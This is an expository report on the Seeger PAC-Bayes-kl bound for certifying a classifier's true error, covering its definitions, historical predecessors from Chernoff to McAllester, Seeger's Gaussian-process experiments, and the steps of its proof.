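# Inverting the Binary KL Divergence to Certify a Classifier's True Error: the Seeger Bound, its Proof, Computation and Alternatives

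## What is being bounded, and the quantities in the bound

In statistical learning theory, the Seeger bound (also the Langford–Seeger or PAC-Bayes-kl bound) is an inequality that limits the error rate of a trained classifier on new data. A classifier is any function that assigns an input to a category, for instance a day's barometer reading to "rain" or "no rain". The bound combines the error rate on a sample of labelled examples with an allowance that depends on the sample's size and on how far training moved from a choice made before anyone looked at the sample. It compares the observed and true error rates by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two coin flips with those probabilities, rather than by subtraction. Inverting this divergence gives the largest true error rate that the inequality permits. That number is a risk certificate, which holds with a probability that the user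 sets in advance.

### Why training error is too optimistic

Each example is a pair (x, y) of an input and its correct label, and the examples come independently from one distribution that nobody knows. A loss function ℓ scores each prediction between 0 and 1. The usual choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The **true risk** of a classifier h is its expected loss on a new example,

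R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)],

which under 0-1 loss is simply the probability of error. The **empirical risk** is the average loss on the n examples at hand:

r(h) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) gives the example of a forecaster that always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. Its empirical risk is 0.38, but its true risk is unknown and might well be 0.5.

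As Alquier (2021) notes at the outset of *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, if a classifier is fixed before the sample arrives, the average of r(h) over all possible samples equals R(h). This equality fails when the classifier is chosen by looking at the sample. Suppose a thousand classifiers all guess by independent coin flips, so that each has a true risk of 0.5, and someone tests them all on the same 100 examples. The best will typically make only about 34 errors, but its true risk is still 0.5, so it will make about 50 errors on the next 100 examples.

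Training is selection of this kind on a much larger scale. A nearest-neighbour rule gives each input the label of the closest stored example, so it makes no errors on its own training set. If the labels are coin flips, its true error rate is still 0.5, an example that *Machine Learning Assessment* (2019) credits to Breiman and colleagues. Neural networks can also fit random labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that AlexNet and other networks reached zero training loss on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, after the labels were replaced with random ones. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the test error at full randomisation is 90%, the same as guessing among ten categories.

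Bradley Efron called this downward bias "optimism" in 1986, as *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) recounts. The bias arises because the fitted model depends on the data used to score it. For 0-1 loss, *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) traces the expected bias to the covariance between the model's predictions and the training labels.

One remedy is to keep some examples out of training and compute r on those alone. But Langford points out that for some learning problems, training on the held-out examples as well would have reduced the true error from 0.5 to 0. A bound that allows the same examples to be used for training and evaluation avoids this loss, but it needs more than r as an input because, as the random labels show, an empirical risk of 0 is compatible with a true risk of 0.9. Whether a low empirical risk is misleading depends on how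 much freedom the training had to fit the sample, so the bound must increase with that freedom.

### What "with probability 1 − δ" promises

No bound computed from a sample can rule out bad luck in the sample. A coin-flipping classifier will, with some absurdly small probability, get 10,000 examples in a row right. The guarantee therefore takes the form

Pr(R ≤ B(S)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where S is the sample, B(S) is the number calculated from it, and the **confidence parameter** δ is the permitted probability of failure. Alquier's specimen certificate has a true risk of at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99, so δ is 0.01.

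The probability is over draws of the sample. Langford stresses that such statements are confidence intervals in the classical sense. If a thousand teams each drew their own sample, trained a classifier and computed a certificate with δ = 0.05, then on average at most 50 of them would get a certificate below their classifier's true risk, and no team could tell from its own sample whether it was one of them. A certificate of 4.8% does not mean that this particular classifier has a 95% probability of erring less than 4.8% of the time, because that would require a probability distribution over R itself, and the bound assumes none.

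The Seeger bound also holds for every possible outcome of training at once, with probability 1 − δ over the draw of the sample. A team can therefore train a thousand times on the same data and keep the run with the lowest certificate without weakening the guarantee. If the bound held only for each run separately, with probability 0.95, about 50 of the thousand certificates could be wrong, and choosing the lowest would tend to select one of them.

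The bound requires few assumptions. Seeger (2002), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, calls his result distribution-free because it holds for any data distribution, even if the assumptions behind the classifier are wrong. Langford considers independent sampling the only assumption that nobody can verify. In the weather example, this assumption holds only approximately, for days that are far apart.

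New examples must also come from the same distribution as the old ones, which can be the harder condition to meet in practice. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies language models that label another model's answers as safe or unsafe. Its R refers to the answers of one fixed generator, with the weights, system prompt, decoding procedure and mix of incoming prompts all unchanged. If a change to the generator shifts this distribution, the certificate needs recomputing.

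### Prior, posterior and the Gibbs classifier

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", Leslie Valiant's name for guarantees of this type. The "Bayes" in PAC-Bayes refers to the use of probability distributions over classifiers in place of single classifiers. Of the two distributions, the **prior** P is chosen without using the n examples, while the **posterior** Q may depend on them in any way.

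The names are somewhat misleading, because Bayes' rule need not connect P to Q. Langford keeps "prior" in quotation marks for that reason, and Hellström, Durisi and colleagues give the same warning in *Generalization Bounds* (2023). P does not have to express anyone's beliefs, and a badly chosen P makes the certificate loose but still valid.

To predict with a distribution, draw from it. The **Gibbs classifier** draws a fresh classifier from Q for each prediction, so that the same input can receive different answers on two occasions. Its true and empirical risks are the averages

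R(Q) = E[R(h)] and r(Q) = E[r(h)], with h drawn from Q.

If Q puts weight 3/4 on a classifier with a true risk of 1% and weight 1/4 on one with 5%, the Gibbs risk is 2%. From here on, R and r without an argument mean these averages.

Few people want to deploy a randomized classifier, and there are two common ways to avoid it. The first is to take a majority vote weighted by Q. Whenever the vote errs on an input, at least half of Q's weight is on classifiers that also err there, so the risk of the vote is at most 2R. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) still relies on this factor of two. The factor is often pessimistic, and Seeger remarks that in practice averaging over Q often does better than drawing from it. The second way is to put all of Q's weight on one classifier. The Gibbs classifier is then that classifier, so the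 certificate applies to it directly. This requires a prior that gives the chosen classifier positive weight, which Lamb and colleagues get by rounding the trained parameters so that the set of possible classifiers is finite.

### What it costs to move from P to Q

The charge for fitting the sample is the KL divergence of Q from P. For a finite set of classifiers,

KL(Q‖P) = Σₕ Q(h) ln(Q(h)/P(h)),

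and for continuous parameters an integral over densities replaces the sum. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. It is infinite if Q gives weight to something that P ruled out.

Take 1,000 classifiers and a prior that gives each a weight of 1/1000. Training picks one, and Q puts all its weight there. Only one term of the sum survives:

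KL(Q‖P) = 1 · ln(1/(1/1000)) = ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats.

This agrees with an older method based on counting predictors. In Alquier's treatment of M candidate predictors, using the data to choose the best one adds a term ln M to the bound. The KL divergence generalises that term to unequal prior weights and to posteriors that spread their weight over several predictors. If Q spreads its weight evenly over ten of the thousand, the divergence falls from ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, to ln 100, or 4.6. If the prior had instead given one predictor a weight of 0.1 and shared the rest equally, choosing that predictor would give a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Choosing any other would give 7.0, only slightly more than the 6.9 under equal weights.

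Langford works out a similar case for continuous parameters, in which P is a Gaussian with unit variance in every direction and Q is the same Gaussian shifted by a distance μ. The divergence is μ²/2, so a divergence of 100 nats corresponds to a shift of about 14 standard deviations along one parameter, or 0.14 standard deviations along each of 10,000 parameters.

### The divergence between two coin flips

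The same formula, applied to two coins, gives the **binary KL**. For success probabilities r and q,

kl(r‖q) = r ln(r/q) + (1−r) ln((1−r)/(1−q)),

with 0 ln 0 counted as 0. "Success" in this setting means that the classifier errs. For r = 0.02 and q = 0.05 the two terms are −0.01833 and 0.03047, and the divergence is 0.0121 nats. Small letters will always mean the divergence between coins, and capitals the divergence between distributions over classifiers.

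The binary KL is not symmetric. Nor does it treat equal gaps equally. Each row below has a gap of three percentage points.

| r | q | kl(r‖q) | kl(q‖r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.0305 | infinite |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.0121 | 0.0163 |
| 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.0043 | 0.0046 |
| 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |

The infinite entry reflects the fact that a classifier with zero true error cannot make errors on 3% of a sample. The reverse can happen, since a classifier with a true error of 3% may make no errors on a small sample.

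In the third column, the binary KL for the same gap is nearly seven times as large at an observed risk of 0.02 as at 0.50, because error counts vary less when errors are rare. In 10,000 trials, a classifier with a true risk of 0.05 makes 500 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 22, so an observed count of 200 would be almost 14 standard deviations too low. With a true risk of 0.53, it makes 5,300 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 50, so an observed count of 5,000 would be only 6 standard deviations too low. A three-point gap is therefore much less likely to arise by chance when errors are rare. The binary KL reflects this difference, whereas subtracting the risks gives 0.03 in both cases.

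Because kl(r‖R) and kl(R‖r) generally differ, this report always puts the empirical risk r first and the true risk R second. Seeger's theorem and *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) have the same order, although the latter uses q for the empirical risk. For fixed r, kl(r‖q) increases from zero as the candidate true risk q increases from r, so an upper bound on kl(r‖R) gives an upper bound on R.

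### The running example

One set of numbers will serve for every comparison between bounds.

| Quantity | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| n | 10,000 | examples used to compute the bound |
| r | 0.02 | empirical Gibbs risk, an average of 200 errors |
| KL(Q‖P) | 100 nats | cost of moving from prior to posterior |
| δ | 0.05 | permitted probability of failure |

A hundred nats corresponds to selecting one classifier from roughly 10⁴³ equally weighted ones, so this training procedure has a great deal of freedom.

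The last three rows and n go into the bound in different places. The Seeger bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, kl(r‖R) ≤ ε for all posteriors at once. The **complexity term** ε, in the version due to Andreas Maurer, is

ε = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

Here ε equals (100 + 8.3)/10,000, or 0.01083. Raising the confidence level adds much less to the numerator than fitting does. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01, for example, would add only 1.6 nats to the 108.3. The largest q with kl(r‖q) ≤ ε is the **upper inverse**, written kl⁻¹(r, ε). It bounds the risk itself rather than the gap between the risk and r.

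With these inputs, the Seeger bound gives an upper limit of about 4.8% on the true risk. For the majority vote the limit would be twice that, about 9.6%. Both are far from **vacuous**, meaning no better than a trivial value such as 1 or the error rate of random guessing. With the same ε but an empirical risk of 0.50, the limit would be 57.3%, which is 7.3 points above the empirical risk instead of 2.8. Solving kl(q‖0.02) = 0.01083 for q, which puts the arguments in the wrong order, gives 4.4%, a lower figure that the theorem does not support.

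## Before 2001: Chernoff, Hoeffding and McAllester's first bound

The method behind the Seeger bound is older than machine learning. By 1934 statisticians could turn an observed error count into an upper limit on a true error rate, provided nobody had used the same data to choose what to measure. In 1969 and 1970 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed tools to remove that condition, as Alquier notes, and the PAC-Bayes approach followed in the late 1990s.

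### One classifier, fixed in advance

Suppose we fix a classifier and then test it on n fresh examples. It errs on each example independently with probability R, so the number of errors K has a binomial distribution with mean nR. By chance, K can fall far below nR and make the classifier look more accurate than it is. Herman Chernoff published in 1952 a bound on the probability of such a low count and credited the argument to Herman Rubin.

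The derivation, which Langford gives in full, starts from Markov's inequality: a non-negative random variable reaches a level a with probability at most its mean divided by a. For any λ > 0, K ≤ k is the same event as e^(−λK) ≥ e^(−λk). Hence

Pr(K ≤ k) ≤ e^(λk) · E[e^(−λK)] = e^(λk) · (R e^(−λ) + 1 − R)ⁿ,

where the last step uses the independence of the examples. With r = k/n, the right-hand side is e^(n·f(λ)), where

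f(λ) = λr + ln(R e^(−λ) + 1 − R).

Any positive λ gives a valid bound, so the best choice is the one that minimises f. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^λ = R(1−r)/(r(1−R)), which is greater than 1 whenever r < R, so λ is positive as required. At this λ the expression inside the logarithm reduces to (1−R)/(1−r), and

f(λ) = r ln(R/r) + (1−r) ln((1−R)/(1−r)) = −kl(r‖R).

The result is the **Chernoff bound** for binomial counts: for r < R,

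Pr(K ≤ k) ≤ e^(−n·kl(r‖R)).

So the binary KL is a well-founded choice of distance between two error rates, because it is the rate, per example, at which a misleading result becomes less likely. For a classifier with a true risk of 5%, the probability of 20 or fewer errors in 1,000 examples is about 8 × 10⁻⁷, and the Chernoff bound on this probability is 5 × 10⁻⁶.

Wassily Hoeffding showed in 1963 that the same bound holds for any loss between 0 and 1. For z in that range, the curve e^(−λz) lies on or below the straight line 1 − z + z e^(−λ) that joins its endpoints. A loss with mean R therefore has an exponential moment no larger than that of a coin that lands heads with probability R, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) still use this form in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* to certify reinforcement-learning controllers on locomotion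 tasks.

### From a tail probability to an upper limit

The Chernoff bound treats R as known and k as random. A person with a test result has the opposite problem. The solution is to go through every candidate value q for the true risk and discard those that make the result too surprising, meaning that a classifier with true risk q would make k or fewer errors with probability below δ. The largest remaining candidate is the upper limit:

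max{q : Pr(K ≤ k when the true risk is q) ≥ δ}.

The true risk R is one of the candidates, and the procedure discards it only when the observed count k satisfies Pr(K ≤ k) < δ. These counts run from zero up to some k₀, so their total probability is Pr(K ≤ k₀), which is below δ. The limit therefore covers R with probability at least 1 − δ.

Clopper and Pearson published limits of this kind in 1934, more than sixty years before the first PAC-Bayes theorem. Langford calls the operation binomial tail inversion and the resulting guarantee the **test set bound**. He considers the bound "essentially, perfectly tight" because, for any sufficiently large true risk, it fails with probability almost exactly δ.

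The same procedure works with the Chernoff bound in place of the exact tail. It then discards a candidate q above r only if e^(−n·kl(r‖q)) < δ, which is to say if kl(r‖q) > ln(1/δ)/n. The largest candidate left is

kl⁻¹(r, ln(1/δ)/n).

This is the same upper inverse as in the Seeger bound, but with a smaller ε. The Chernoff bound overstates the tail probability, so it rules out fewer candidates than the exact calculation and gives a somewhat higher limit.

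### Hoeffding's square root

Neither inversion has a closed formula. The usual way to get one is **Pinsker's inequality**, which for two coins is

kl(r‖q) ≥ 2(q−r)².

The proof compares how fast the two sides grow as q increases from r. The left-hand side grows at the rate (q−r)/(q(1−q)), which is at least 4(q−r) because q(1−q) is never more than 1/4. The right-hand side grows at the rate 4(q−r). Both sides are zero at q = r, so the left-hand side is at least as large as the right for every q above r. The argument for q below r is symmetric.

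Putting this into kl(r‖R) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n and solving for R gives the familiar form of **Hoeffding's inequality**: with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ r + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Alquier proves Hoeffding's inequality without the binary KL, by bounding the exponential moment of the gap with that of a normal distribution. Langford, in *Quantitatively Tight Sample Complexity Bounds*, similarly describes the inequality as the result of fitting a Gaussian to the binomial distribution with the largest variance. A coin that lands heads with probability q has variance q(1−q), which is largest at q = 1/2, so Hoeffding's inequality in effect uses the variance of a fair coin for every classifier's errors.

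Pinsker's inequality is a poor approximation for good classifiers. When q is close to r, the binary KL is about (q−r)²/(2q(1−q)). At q = 0.5 the multiplier of (q−r)² is 2, the same as in Pinsker's inequality. At q = 0.02 it is about 25, so Pinsker's inequality loses more than nine tenths of the divergence. Later authors found closed formulas that keep more of it. When the classifier makes no errors on the sample, kl(0‖q) = −ln(1−q), which is at least q, so the limit on q is at most ln(1/δ)/n. This limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while Hoeffding's allowance shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

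Suppose a classifier makes 20 errors on 1,000 held-out examples, and δ = 0.05, so that ln(1/δ) = 2.996. Hoeffding's allowance is √(2.996/2000) = 0.0387, which gives an upper limit of 5.9% on the true error. Solving kl(0.02‖q) = 0.002996 gives 3.3%. The exact limit is 2.9%, the q at which the probability of 20 or fewer errors is 0.05. The Chernoff bound on that probability is 0.21 at the same q, which is why the kl limit is higher. The table also covers 0 and 500 errors.

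| Errors in 1,000 | Hoeffding | kl inversion | Exact binomial inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 5.9% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| 500 | 53.9% | 53.9% | 52.6% |

With no errors, kl inversion and the exact method give the same bound, since both reduce to (1−q)ⁿ = δ. With 500 errors, kl inversion has no visible advantage over Hoeffding. Inverting the binary KL helps most at the low error rates that people want from a classifier.

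The choice of bound can affect a conclusion even at moderate error rates. For the forecaster that was wrong on 38 days out of 100, Langford computes two-sided intervals with δ = 0.1. The square-root interval runs from 0.26 to 0.50 and the exact one from 0.30 to 0.47, so only the exact interval clearly excludes an error rate of one half.

Langford also warns against the common shortcut of taking the sample mean plus a multiple of its estimated standard deviation. After a test with no errors, the estimated deviation is zero, so the interval has zero width and implies that the classifier is certain to be perfect. For 20 errors in 1,000, the one-sided 95% version gives an upper limit of 2.7%, which is slightly optimistic compared with the exact limit of 2.9%.

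### Choosing after seeing the data

All of this depends on K being binomial, which is true only if someone chose the classifier without looking at the n examples. Langford's one requirement for the test set bound is that the learner commit to a classifier before knowing the test examples.

The best of the thousand coin-flipping classifiers in the previous section made about 34 errors on 100 examples. Inverting the binary KL at δ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of 46% on its true risk, which is actually 50%. Each classifier's limit, taken alone, holds with probability at least 95%, but picking the classifier with the fewest errors tends to select one whose limit has failed.

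The standard fix is the **union bound**: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are dependent. If the limit for each of M classifiers fails with probability at most δ/M, the probability that any of them fails is at most δ. The limit is therefore safe to use even for a classifier chosen using the data. This replaces ln(1/δ) in the formulas with ln M + ln(1/δ), which adds 6.9 nats for a thousand classifiers. The coin-flipper's limit rises from 46% to 56%, which is above its true error.

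Equal shares are impossible when there are infinitely many classifiers, and even with finitely many they may be a waste. If the classifiers form a countable list, one can instead give classifier h the share δP(h), where the weights P(h) add up to 1 and do not depend on the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, it then holds for every h at once that

R(h) ≤ kl⁻¹(r(h), (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/n).

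Langford calls results of this type Occam's razor bounds. As *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) points out, the same allocation turns any test set bound into a bound for training data. Loosening the inequality above with Pinsker's gives the version that David McAllester noted in 1998, and that McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, restates:

R(h) ≤ r(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

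McAllester reads ln(1/P(h)) as the length of a description of h, so the bound is lowest for classifiers that fit well and have short descriptions. Andrew Barron had obtained a similar trade-off in 1991, but his result bounds the expected risk in terms of the candidates' true risks, which are unknown, so nobody could compute a certificate from it.

The weights P(h) are the earliest form of the prior from the previous section. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) still recommends the countable version, along with PAC-Bayes bounds, for very large models.

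Because this argument handles one classifier at a time, exact binomial inversion still works, with δP(h) in place of δ. If the posterior in the running example puts all its weight on one classifier h, a divergence of 100 nats means that P(h) = e^(−100). The Hoeffding form then gives a limit of 9.2%, kl inversion 4.70% and exact inversion 4.65%. Exact inversion improves on kl inversion by 0.05 percentage points here, compared with 0.4 in the held-out example, because the divergence term dominates the bound.

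### From weights to a divergence

Weighting single classifiers fails when the parameters are real numbers, because a prior with a continuous density gives each classifier probability zero, which makes ln(1/P(h)) infinite and the bound vacuous. *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014) points out that, even for countable lists, the union bound is crude when many classifiers have nearly the same losses. If two classifiers agree on almost every input, their error bounds tend to fail on the same samples, but the union bound adds the two failure probabilities as though the failures never overlapped.

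McAllester avoided this problem by no longer requiring a single classifier. There were also practical reasons to do this. In speech recognition, engineers blended models that predict a word from the two preceding words with simpler ones, and McAllester reports that selecting one model by its description length did much worse than such a blend. Mixtures of pruned decision trees raise the same issue, since they can involve exponentially many trees.

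John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson had taken a step in this direction in 1997. According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), that line of work concerned binary classification in the realizable setting, where some available classifier makes no errors, and the name "PAC-Bayesian" came from McAllester. The abstract of McAllester (1999), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, the journal version of the 1998 paper, promises guarantees for any prior on any space of classifiers. The 1998 theorem covered a classifier drawn from a set U according to the prior, rescaled so that the weights within U add up to 1. For such a posterior the density ratio between Q and P is 1/P(U) everywhere on U, so

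KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(U)).

The penalty depends on the prior weight of the whole set, which can be substantial even when each classifier in it has probability zero. A continuum of classifiers with a hundredth of the prior weight therefore has the same penalty, 4.6 nats, as ten out of a thousand equally weighted classifiers.

The extension to arbitrary posteriors came from McAllester (1999), in *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging*, a conference paper of July 1999. In the form that Alquier quotes, with the original constants, **McAllester's theorem** is that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors Q at once,

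R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln n + 8)/(2n − 1)).

If Q puts all its weight on one classifier h, then KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(h)), and the bound reduces to the weighted union bound, apart from the terms (5/2) ln n + 8 and a slightly smaller denominator.

McAllester later published a shorter proof with better constants and credited Robert Schapire with its main idea. Here Δ(h) denotes the gap |R(h) − r(h)|.

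1. For a fixed classifier, Hoeffding's inequality in both directions gives Pr(Δ(h) ≥ x) ≤ 2e^(−2nx²). It follows by integration that the mean of e^((2n−1)Δ(h)²) over samples is at most 4n. The multiplier has to be a little under the 2n in the tail, or the integral would diverge, and this is where the odd-looking 2n − 1 comes from.
2. Since P does not depend on the sample, the average of this quantity over classifiers drawn from P also has a mean of at most 4n. By Markov's inequality, the average is at most 4n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.
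3. On any sample where that holds, every posterior Q satisfies (2n−1)·E[Δ(h)²] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(4n/δ), with h drawn from Q.
4. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so taking the root bounds the average gap itself, and with it R(Q) − r(Q).

Rounding ln 4 up to 2 makes the numerator under the root KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2. Langford, Seeger and Megiddo already used the theorem with these smaller constants in *An Improved Predictive Accuracy Bound for Averaging Classifiers*.

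The third step takes the place of the union bound. If the average of the exponentiated gap under P is small, the gap can be large only where P has little weight, and a posterior concentrated there has a large divergence from P. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls the underlying inequality change of measure and emphasises that it is deterministic. Randomness enters only in the second step, through a single random number, so the number of posteriors doesn't matter.

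Exact binomial inversion does not fit this scheme. Langford's proof of the test set bound relies on the error count of one fixed classifier being a binomial variable. A posterior spread over many classifiers has no such count, because r(Q) averages the results of classifiers with different true risks on the same examples, and n·r(Q) need not even be a whole number. For a Q fixed in advance, one could draw a fresh classifier from Q for each test example and get a binomial count with error probability R(Q). But when Q depends on the data, the bound must account for that selection, and a union bound would have to divide δ among uncountably many posteriors. An exponential moment averaged over P, unlike a binomial tail, can be converted into a bound for every Q, so the bounds for general posteriors grew out of Chernoff's method.

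In the running example, McAllester's original theorem adds √(134.0/19,999), or 8.2 percentage points, to the empirical risk of 2%. This gives a certificate of 10.2%, against 4.8% from the Seeger bound. The constants from 2003 reduce it to 9.6%. Even with only the 100 nats of divergence in the numerator, it would be about 9.1%, so most of the excess over the Seeger bound comes from the square root, which adds the same amount to an empirical risk of 2% as to one of 50%.

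## 2001 to 2004: the Seeger bound and its proof

The square root in McAllester's theorem comes from Hoeffding's inequality. In January 2001, John Langford of Carnegie Mellon University and Matthias Seeger, then a doctoral student in Edinburgh, published a technical report, *Bounds for Averaging Classifiers*. It used the Chernoff bound instead of Hoeffding's inequality, and so kept the binary KL. Langford notes that substituting one inequality for the other is not enough, and gives a separate proof. Seeger found a much shorter proof in 2002, and Andreas Maurer tightened the result in 2004.

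### The theorem

Fix a prior P before the sample arrives, and let the loss be 0-1. In the form that Seeger proves, with probability at least 1 − δ over samples of n independent examples, every posterior Q satisfies

kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln((n+1)/δ))/n.

Solving this for R(Q) gives the certificate. In the running example it is 4.85%, about half the 9.6% from McAllester's bound with its improved constants. If the classifier had made no errors on the sample, the certificate would be 1.1% and McAllester's bound would give 7.6%.

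Langford's statement of the theorem has ln(2n/δ) in place of ln((n+1)/δ) and divides by n − 1. Its proof finds the largest mean of e^((n−1)·kl(r(h)‖R(h))) that the Chernoff bounds on the two tails of r(h) allow, which is 2n. With n instead of n − 1 in the exponent, this maximum would depend on the unknown true risk and grow without limit as that risk approached zero. Seeger works directly with the binomial probabilities, so the exponent can be n.

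In *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, Langford and Caruana credit the proof to the 2001 report. They used the bound with only 100 examples to obtain a nonvacuous limit on the true error of a small neural network with random noise on its weights.

### Gaussian processes and handwritten digits

Seeger wanted guarantees for Gaussian process classifiers. Such a classifier gives each input a hidden real-valued score and predicts one of two labels from the score's sign. Its prior is a distribution over score functions, in which the scores at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A covariance function, or kernel, makes similar inputs likely to have similar scores. The exact Bayesian posterior is intractable, so practitioners approximate it with a Gaussian.

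This approximation makes both inputs to the bound easy to compute. If the score at an input has posterior mean μ and standard deviation σ, the Gibbs classifier errs on the label y = ±1 with probability Φ(−yμ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Averaging this probability over the sample gives r. The divergence KL(Q‖P) has a closed formula, even though P and Q are distributions over functions with infinitely many degrees of freedom. The data change the prior only through the scores at the n training inputs, so KL(Q‖P) equals the divergence between two n-dimensional Gaussians.

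A bound based on counting parameters would be useless for such a model. Seeger's thesis, *Bayesian Gaussian Process Models* (2003), gives a simple argument against counting them. Adding parameters that do not affect the predictions leaves the divergence unchanged, because their conditional distribution is the same in the Bayesian posterior as in the prior.

Seeger tested the bound on the task of telling twos from threes in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Seeger shrank the images from 28 by 28 pixels to 8 by 8 and had 12,089 training images to draw from and a test set of 1,000. Each experiment had ten runs with δ = 0.01. Seeger chose the kernel's two parameters on separate images in each run, so that the prior did not depend on the n examples in the bound. The table gives averages over the runs for two approximations. The Laplace method fits a Gaussian around the posterior's peak,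 and the sparse method bases its predictions on a tenth of the training examples.

| Method | n | Empirical Gibbs risk | Gibbs error on test set | Seeger bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 500 | 3.6% | 4.7% | 18.2% |
| Laplace | 1,000 | 2.7% | 3.6% | 13.1% |
| Laplace | 2,000 | 2.4% | 2.8% | 10.9% |
| Laplace | 5,000 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 7.6% |
| Laplace | 9,000 | 1.8% | 1.7% | 7.1% |
| Sparse | 5,000 | 1.5% | 2.1% | 6.7% |
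| Sparse | 9,000 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 5.0% |

These averages imply a rough value for the divergence. For the Laplace method it is about 39 nats at n = 500 and 254 nats at n = 9,000, so it grows by a factor of 6.5 while the sample grows by a factor of 18. Most of the improvement in the bound comes from this fall in divergence per example. For the sparse method at n = 9,000 the divergence is about 209 nats, for which McAllester's bound with the 2003 constants would give about 12.2% instead of 5.0%.

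Other bounds of the time did much worse on the same task. Seeger compared the results with a compression bound, which applies when a subset of the training examples is enough to reproduce the classifier. The remaining examples then serve as a test set, and a union bound covers every choice of subset. The compression bound for the sparse method was 30% at both sample sizes. For support vector machines, the most popular kernel classifiers of the time, it was 25% at n = 5,000 and 21% at n = 9,000, although their test errors were below 0.5%. A margin bound for support vector machines was 16.28 at n = 5,000, which is vacuous because it is above 1.

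For the sparse method, the Seeger bound was more than three times the test error. Seeger regarded such bounds as "secondary safety nets" and advised choosing models by a more accurate criterion, such as cross-validation. In six trials with different kernel widths, the bound followed the test error quite closely, but Seeger declined to conclude much from this. The gap between the bound and the test error was about ten times as large as the variation in either.

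### From one classifier to all posteriors

Maurer's theorem has the same form as Seeger's, with 2√n in place of n + 1. *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2013), the revised version of the 2004 paper, uses the same four ingredients as Seeger's proof but estimates one sum more closely. D(h) denotes kl(r(h)‖R(h)), the divergence between the observed and true error rates of a single classifier h.

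The proof begins by passing from averages to individual classifiers. The binary KL is **jointly convex**: if we average two pairs (r₁, R₁) and (r₂, R₂), the divergence of the averaged pair is at most the average of the two divergences. This follows from the joint convexity of a ln(a/b), since the binary KL is a sum of two such terms. Jensen's inequality extends the statement from two pairs to any distribution, so that

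kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ E[D(h)], with h drawn from Q.

Suppose Q gives equal weight to two classifiers. One has an empirical risk of 0 and a true risk of 0.03, and the other has risks of 0.04 and 0.07. Their divergences are 0.0305 and 0.0081, with an average of 0.0193. The divergence between the averaged risks, 0.02 and 0.05, is 0.0121. The inequality holds because this is smaller than the average divergence, and the slack between them is one reason the final bound is not exact.

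Next comes the **change of measure**, which replaces an average over Q by an average over P. Define

Z = E[e^(n·D(h))], with h drawn from P,

and a new distribution G(h) = P(h)·e^(n·D(h))/Z, which shifts the prior's weight towards classifiers whose empirical risk is misleading. A KL divergence is never negative, so

0 ≤ KL(Q‖G) = KL(Q‖P) − n·E[D(h)] + ln Z, with h drawn from Q.

Rearranging gives

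n·E[D(h)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln Z.

This holds for every sample and every Q, with no probability involved. Equality occurs when Q is G, the posterior that takes the most advantage of an unrepresentative sample. No learner could construct G, since it depends on the true risks, but the theorem has to cover it.

All that remains is to show that Z, which does not depend on Q, is rarely large.

### How the true risk cancels

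Consider one classifier h, fixed before the sample, with true risk R strictly between 0 and 1. It makes exactly k errors with probability

C(n,k)·R^k·(1−R)^(n−k),

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n examples it gets wrong. When it does so, r(h) = k/n, and the definition of the binary KL gives

e^(n·kl(k/n‖R)) = (k/n)^k·(1−k/n)^(n−k) / (R^k·(1−R)^(n−k)).

The denominator is the same expression in R that appears in the probability. Multiplying the two and summing over k therefore gives a mean over samples without R:

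E[e^(n·D(h))] = Σₖ C(n,k)·(k/n)^k·(1−k/n)^(n−k), for k from 0 to n.

With two examples, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1 = 2.5, whether the classifier errs 1% or 50% of the time. The binary KL is convenient here because the exponential grows in exact proportion as an error count becomes less likely under R. If R is 0 or 1, the observed risk always equals the true risk and the mean is 1.

Each term of the sum is the probability that a coin with bias k/n lands heads exactly k times in n flips. A probability is at most 1 and there are n + 1 terms, so the sum is at most n + 1, which is Seeger's estimate.

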